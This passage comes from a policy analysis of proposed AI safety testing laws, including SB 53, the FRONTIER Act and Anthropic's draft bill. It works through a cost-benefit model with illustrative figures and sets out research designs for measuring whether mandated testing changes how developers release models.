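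A regulator would struggle more with the next step, showing that the benefits bear a reasonable relationship to the costs. The Commission had accident reports for window cords, but *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, notes that none of the incidents leading AI developers have disclosed caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. Future evidence may come from confidential reports, and under the window cord ruling an AI regulator would have to publish redacted versions of the reports behind its rules.

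### Is the remaining gap modest?

The share of developers that publish tests is a poor measure of how large the gap in voluntary testing is, because one untested model could cause most of the harm that a testing law exists to prevent. By contrast, the modest gap in *Brown*, the video game case, consisted of many separate sales, each with a small and uncertain effect, so closing a few percentage points would have done little.

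xAI's unexplained revision of its framework suggests that a legal duty would not close the whole gap either. As in *Brown*, the useful comparison is between voluntary practice and what firms would actually do under the law.

### A calculation for five developers

The with-and-without comparison can be written as a sum over the developers that a law covers:

added benefit = sum of (p × q × H)

Here p is the chance that the developer would not have tested to the required standard without the law. The second term, q, is the chance that such a test would change a release decision that the developer's own testing would have left unchanged. H is the harm avoided when the decision changes. The figures below are invented and cover one major release from each of five developers.

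| Developer | p now | q | H ($ million) | Benefit now ($ million) | Benefit with a 10% chance of lapse ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 5% | 2,000 | 0 | 10 |
| B | 0% | 5% | 2,000 | 0 | 10 |
| C | 10% | 5% | 2,000 | 10 | 19 |
| D | 50% | 4% | 1,000 | 20 | 22 |
| E | 90% | 2% | 500 | 9 | 9.1 |
| Total | | | | 39 | 70.1 |

Suppose that proving compliance costs each developer $5 million, or $25 million in total, and that a full set of tests costs another $10 million for each developer that would not otherwise have run them. The expected cost of additional tests is $15 million, so under current practice the law's total cost of $40 million slightly exceeds its $39 million in benefits.

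The last column adds a 10% chance that a developer now testing to the standard would stop without the law. The first term becomes p + (1 − p) × 10%, which is 10% for A and 55% for D. The benefit rises to $70.1 million and the cost to $43.5 million, a net gain of $26.6 million. Nearly all of the increase comes from A, B and C, the developers that already test most. The law would break even if the chance of stopping were about 0.4%.

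If every developer has the same p, the result depends on it as follows.

| Chance that each developer would not have tested | Benefit ($ million) | Cost ($ million) | Net ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 25 | −25 |
| 5% | 17.5 | 27.5 | −10 |
| 10% | 35 | 30 | +5 |
| 25% | 87.5 | 37.5 | +50 |
| 50% | 175 | 50 | +125 |

The switching value is a p of about 8%, but its exact level matters less than how it changes with q and the harm avoided. It would rise to 20% if the law let developers release a model whatever the tests found and this halved q. It would fall to about 4% if an outside body could stop a release and this doubled q. The harm avoided matters even more and is the least certain figure. If harms were ten times larger, the law would break even at a p of 0.7%, but if they were ten times smaller, it would never break even, because each additional test would cost more than it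 was worth.

Averaging p and q across developers can overstate a mandate's effect. Suppose half of all developers test anyway and would act on one bad result in ten, while the other half don't test and would ignore any result. The average p is 50% and the average q is 5%, so an analyst using these averages would estimate that a mandate changes 2.5% of releases. It would change none, because the developers it forces to test would ignore the results. A developer that tests only because the law requires it is probably less likely to act on the results, so an analyst should estimate q for those developers separately.

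The value of a delay also depends on how soon rivals release equally dangerous models. If holding back A's model for a year avoids $2 billion in harm, but a rival releases such a model after a month, the delay avoids only about $167 million. A mandate that covers every capable rival can therefore raise H for developers that already test. This calculation leaves out the cost of delaying harmless models after false alarms, which would reduce the benefit.

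### Stopping rivals from cutting their tests

Anthropic (2025) used this chance of lapse to argue for SB 53, warning that without the law developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programmes to compete. This argument can hold even if p is low today, because competition could raise p later.

Competition has already weakened promises to pause, but there is less evidence that it has reduced testing. Anthropic's commercial interest in constraining its rivals doesn't make its argument for regulation wrong. That argument supports a law that sets minimum testing requirements more strongly than it supports SB 53, which lets a developer drop a test from its framework.

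A mandate could also reach developers that do not test at all, depending on its thresholds. Suppose a start-up has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations, earns $100 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI over three years. California's main duties would not apply because the start-up's revenue is below $500 million. The FRONTIER Act's second tier would apply because it starts at $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending over three years.

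The FRONTIER Act would require only its top tier of developers, which starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over three years, to hire licensed verifiers to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. A start-up in a lower tier would need an annual audit of whether it followed its own framework, but no outside judgement of the safeguards themselves unless the framework provided for one. The most demanding duty would therefore fall on the developers that already test most. That would be a poor way to get more firms to start testing. It is easier to defend as a way to get independent review, which even the largest developers rarely obtain, for the models likely to do the most damage.

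The computing thresholds may also miss more capable models over time. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* estimates that algorithmic efficiency often doubles every 16 months. If so, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take half as many after 16 months and an eighth as many after four years. The leading developers would still be covered, because they keep training larger models, but a developer catching up with today's capabilities could stay below the threshold. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it, so only Congress could lower it.

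### Weak methods, formalities and wasted cost

Opponents can reply that testing is too immature to put into law. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges in its Advanced AI Framework that evaluating frontier AI is a young field and that a mature group of independent evaluators does not yet exist. A statute that named today's tests could require developers to keep running hacking challenges that their models already solve almost perfectly.

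Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, answers that the FRONTIER Act names no testing method. The government would license competing verifiers and revoke the licences of those whose work failed. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to review the minimum requirements every year and to revoke a licence when new technology makes a verifier's methods obsolete. These provisions meet the objection about outdated methods, but the developer chooses the verifier, as carbon project developers chose their auditors, and this raises another objection.

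The threat of losing a licence only weakly disciplines a verifier when the failure that would trigger the loss is a rare catastrophe, because a lenient verifier could keep its clients for years before anything went wrong. Anthropic's framework warns of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government rate evaluators and assign the better ones to developers at random. Random assignment would remove much of the incentive to be lenient.

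Mandatory tests could also become a formality. The Reason Foundation cites SB 53's quarterly summaries on internal use, which large developers owe even when nothing has changed. It thinks the summaries will be useful only if California's emergency services office analyses them and shares what it learns. A duty like this raises the cost in every row of the calculation without raising q. Requiring a report only when a new model is materially more capable or its safeguards are weaker, the trigger Anthropic's framework proposes for system cards, would avoid some of the waste.

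The objection that testing doesn't change decisions is more serious, and its strength depends on what happens after a bad result. Under OpenAI's published proposal, an outside evaluator could not block a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, under which government could block or reverse a deployment that failed its tests. An evaluator that can't block a release can still influence it if the report goes to a regulator or the public, or if the developer fears being sued for ignoring it. But the developer can weigh those consequences against the revenue from releasing on time.

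### The federal bills

Obernolte and Trahan released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, in June 2026 and then split it into separate bills. The draft relied on private audits after training and gave the government no veto over releases, according to IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI*. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Another July bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, concerns developers' ability to shut systems down (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*).

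In October, Anthropic gave lawmakers its own draft bill. A company spokesperson said it represented the proposals in the June framework, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, which also draws on a Politico report.

| | FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Anthropic's draft, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to test | Developers follow their own frameworks, subject to minimum requirements that the Commerce Department sets | Developers must test for serious risks |
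| Outside check | Annual audit, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers | Periodic evaluation by evaluators registered with the Commerce Department |
| Who can stop a model | The Secretary of Commerce, for up to 45 days provisionally or 90 days after a final finding, which is renewable | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |
| Ground for stopping it | Imminent catastrophic risk | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
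| State laws | Bars state duties on the same subjects | Overrides certain state laws |

Both bills would do more than SB 53 to set a minimum standard. Under the FRONTIER Act, much would depend on the minimum requirements, which the Under Secretary would have to write within 180 days of enactment. If these specified which risks to test for and how much effort to put into finding them, a developer could no longer comply by promising little. If they only repeated the headings in the bill, the law would work much like SB 53. The penalty is up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, so a developer that released a model and went 30 days without the required report could be fined up to $30 million.

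Neither bill would generally require a model to pass a test before release. Each allows a model to be stopped only when disaster is imminent, but evaluations are more likely to produce ambiguous results, such as evidence that a model might help a novice build a weapon. Fathom, which supports the FRONTIER Act, wants the government to have more tools to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

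Anthropic's June framework went further than its reported draft. One of its options would let an agency seek to bar a developer from releasing new models if it had skipped a required evaluation, or if an evaluator had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The reported draft requires an imminent risk, which would be harder to prove. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. In June, Anthropic also wrote that Congress should not override state laws without a rigorous federal regime. The draft would override some of them, so it would add something in California only if its duties are stronger than the ones it removes.

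The bills might reduce the chance that a dangerous result stops a release. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used its export powers to impose a suspension on Anthropic, which lasted nearly three weeks according to CNA. The FRONTIER Act would make its own emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic's draft would bar all other federal agencies from suspending a model. Such limits protect companies from arbitrary orders, which may make developers more willing to share results. But the baseline includes the power the government used in June, and leaving it out would overstate what either bill adds.

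Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that by 1 December Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act and might proceed without Obernolte. The new version would override only less stringent state laws, which would remove most of the risk of a negative effect. It would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. Democrats won control of both chambers in November, and Congress will have to start over on any bill it doesn't pass before the new session in January.

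### What evidence could settle it

The laws take effect on different dates between August 2025 and August 2027, and difference-in-differences studies usually start from this kind of variation. But a leading developer usually releases the same model everywhere, so it has no unregulated branch to use as a comparison. The EU's delay for older models is more useful, because researchers could check whether a developer tests its pre-August 2025 models more thoroughly as the 2027 deadline approaches. They would have to separate this from retesting prompted by better methods or new incidents.

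Researchers could also compare developers or models on either side of a threshold, much as they compare counties just above and just below an air quality limit. California's main duties apply to a developer with $520 million in revenue but not to one with $480 million. Models trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations fall under the EU's duties but not the American ones. Developers can influence which side of a threshold they fall on, though, and those that stay below it might not be the most cautious. Researchers would also need reliable figures for training compute, which companies often keep secret.

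Comparing tests within one developer avoids many differences between companies. Under SB 53, the tests that a developer promises in its framework are compulsory and the rest are optional. Suppose a developer ran 90% of its promised tests and 70% of its optional ones before the law, and 98% and 66% afterwards. The difference-in-differences estimate is 12 percentage points. If optional testing fell because the developer moved staff to the compulsory tests, 4 of those points are displacement. The estimate also provides little evidence about tests that developers never promised, and they may promise mainly the ones they intended to run.

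A test cannot have affected the decision to release a model publicly, or to start using it internally, if the test finished after that had already happened. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would publish a transparency report on or before the day of release, but the report would not necessarily show when they decided to release. A regulator could ask developers to file their planned release date, access rules and safeguards confidentially before testing. Comparing the plan with what they did would give a direct but imperfect estimate of q. The regulator would have to check the plan against internal records, because a developer could file a loose plan to make its tests appear to have tightened it.

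A Ninth Circuit ruling for xAI might also provide evidence if it were broad enough to end SB 53's publication duties. Researchers could then check whether developers kept publishing, much as the Federal Trade Commission monitored shops after *Brown*. They would need to watch for several years and account for the EU's duties and for developers that expected a new law.

### The limits of a handful of firms

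Any of these studies would cover very few companies. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Scott Franklin says the bill focuses on a "handful of companies". Suppose a study compares five developers, two of them exempt because they fall below a threshold, and both exempt developers test less than the other three. There are ten ways to pick two developers out of five, so even this perfect pattern would occur by chance one time in ten. Economists usually want that probability to be below one in twenty. With four exempt developers out of nine, a perfect pattern would occur by chance one time in 126, which would be convincing, but real data rarely show a perfect pattern.

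Studying many releases from each developer adds less evidence than their number suggests, because one developer's releases share the same staff, framework and management. If a law makes one developer test more and its rivals copy it, comparing them will understate the law's effect. An event like the attack on Hugging Face can also change every developer's practice at once.

Researchers cannot measure the catastrophes themselves. If developers release 20 major models in a year and none causes a disaster, the upper 95% confidence limit on the risk is still about 14% per release. After 100 releases without a disaster, it would still be about 3%. Studies can measure whether a law leads to more tests, earlier results, stronger safeguards or delayed releases. Whether those changes prevented a disaster will remain a matter of judgement, and H will still be the least certain number in the calculation.
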